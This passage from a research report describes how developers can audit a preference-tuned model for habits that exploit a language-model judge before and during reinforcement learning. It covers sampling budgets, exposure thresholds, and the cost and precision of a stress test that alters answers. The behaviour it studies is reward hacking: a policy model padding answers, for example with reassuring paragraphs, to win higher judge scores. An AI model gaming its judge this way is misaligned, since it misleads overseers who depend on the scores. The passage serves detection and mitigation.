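The developer first samples the preference-tuned checkpoint on prompts from the planned reinforcement learning. Lyu and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 250 problems, or 4,000 answers, about 5% of what one of their GRPO runs generates. The developer then looks for recurring patterns in the answers and tests the later judge on each one. Testing fourteen patterns on 471 problems, as Lyu and colleagues did, takes about 6,600 verdicts, compared with 76,800 in a 300-step run.

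For advice or creative writing, where the judge gives scores, the developer could add a reassuring paragraph to some answers, remove one from others and see how the scores change. A reference judge would estimate how much of the change was justified. If the reference judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, grading all 4,000 samples with it would cost more than all the judging in the training run, so it should grade only answers with suspicious features.

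Auditing the SFT checkpoint in the same way would show what preference tuning had added. If the paragraph appeared in 10% of answers before preference tuning and 40% after, the same judge would be grading answers that contain it four times as often.

A sample of 4,000 is large enough for a run like Lyu and colleagues'. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off within 300 steps. With 256 answers per step, even a pattern that the judge always accepts must appear in at least 0.75% of answers to reach that exposure, or about 30 of the 4,000. Rarer patterns could take off in longer runs, which would need larger samples.

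If the audit finds a problem, the developer can remove the preference pairs that produced the habit and repeat the tuning. Preparing the policy differently may also help, as on-policy distillation did against empty claims of meeting a rubric, but this method has not been tested on habits that came from a judge's preferences. The developer would also have to repeat the audit afterward, because another pattern may then have the highest exposure.

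### Detecting exploitation during training

An audit can miss habits that first appear during reinforcement learning. Shihab, Akter and Sharma's Evaluator Stress Test (2026) changes features of an output that shouldn't affect its quality, such as formatting, and checks whether the score changes. They report that 78.4% of the cases it flagged were real exploitation (precision) and that it detected 81.7% of such cases (recall).

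These figures come from 2,156 expert-labelled episodes of Atari games, simulated robots and other small environments, so they don't show how well the stress test works on a policy trained with a language-model judge. An earlier version of the paper, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), reports the same two figures for a different method, a set of six detectors, so it is unclear how much of the reported accuracy comes from the stress test. Some of those detectors compare the reward with the true objective, which nobody can measure directly for advice or creative writing.

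Precision also depends on how common exploitation is. If a fifth of the labelled episodes involved exploitation, the reported figures would imply that the test wrongly flags about 5.6% of honest episodes. If only 1% of a policy's answers exploited the judge, the same test would flag about seven honest answers for every exploit it caught, and its precision would fall to 13%.

The earlier version reports that its detectors add less than 5% to computation. With a language-model judge, each altered answer needs another verdict, so testing every answer once would double the computation needed for judging, while testing one answer in twenty would add 5%. Such a sample should be enough to reveal a habit spreading through the policy's answers, even if many individual alarms are false.
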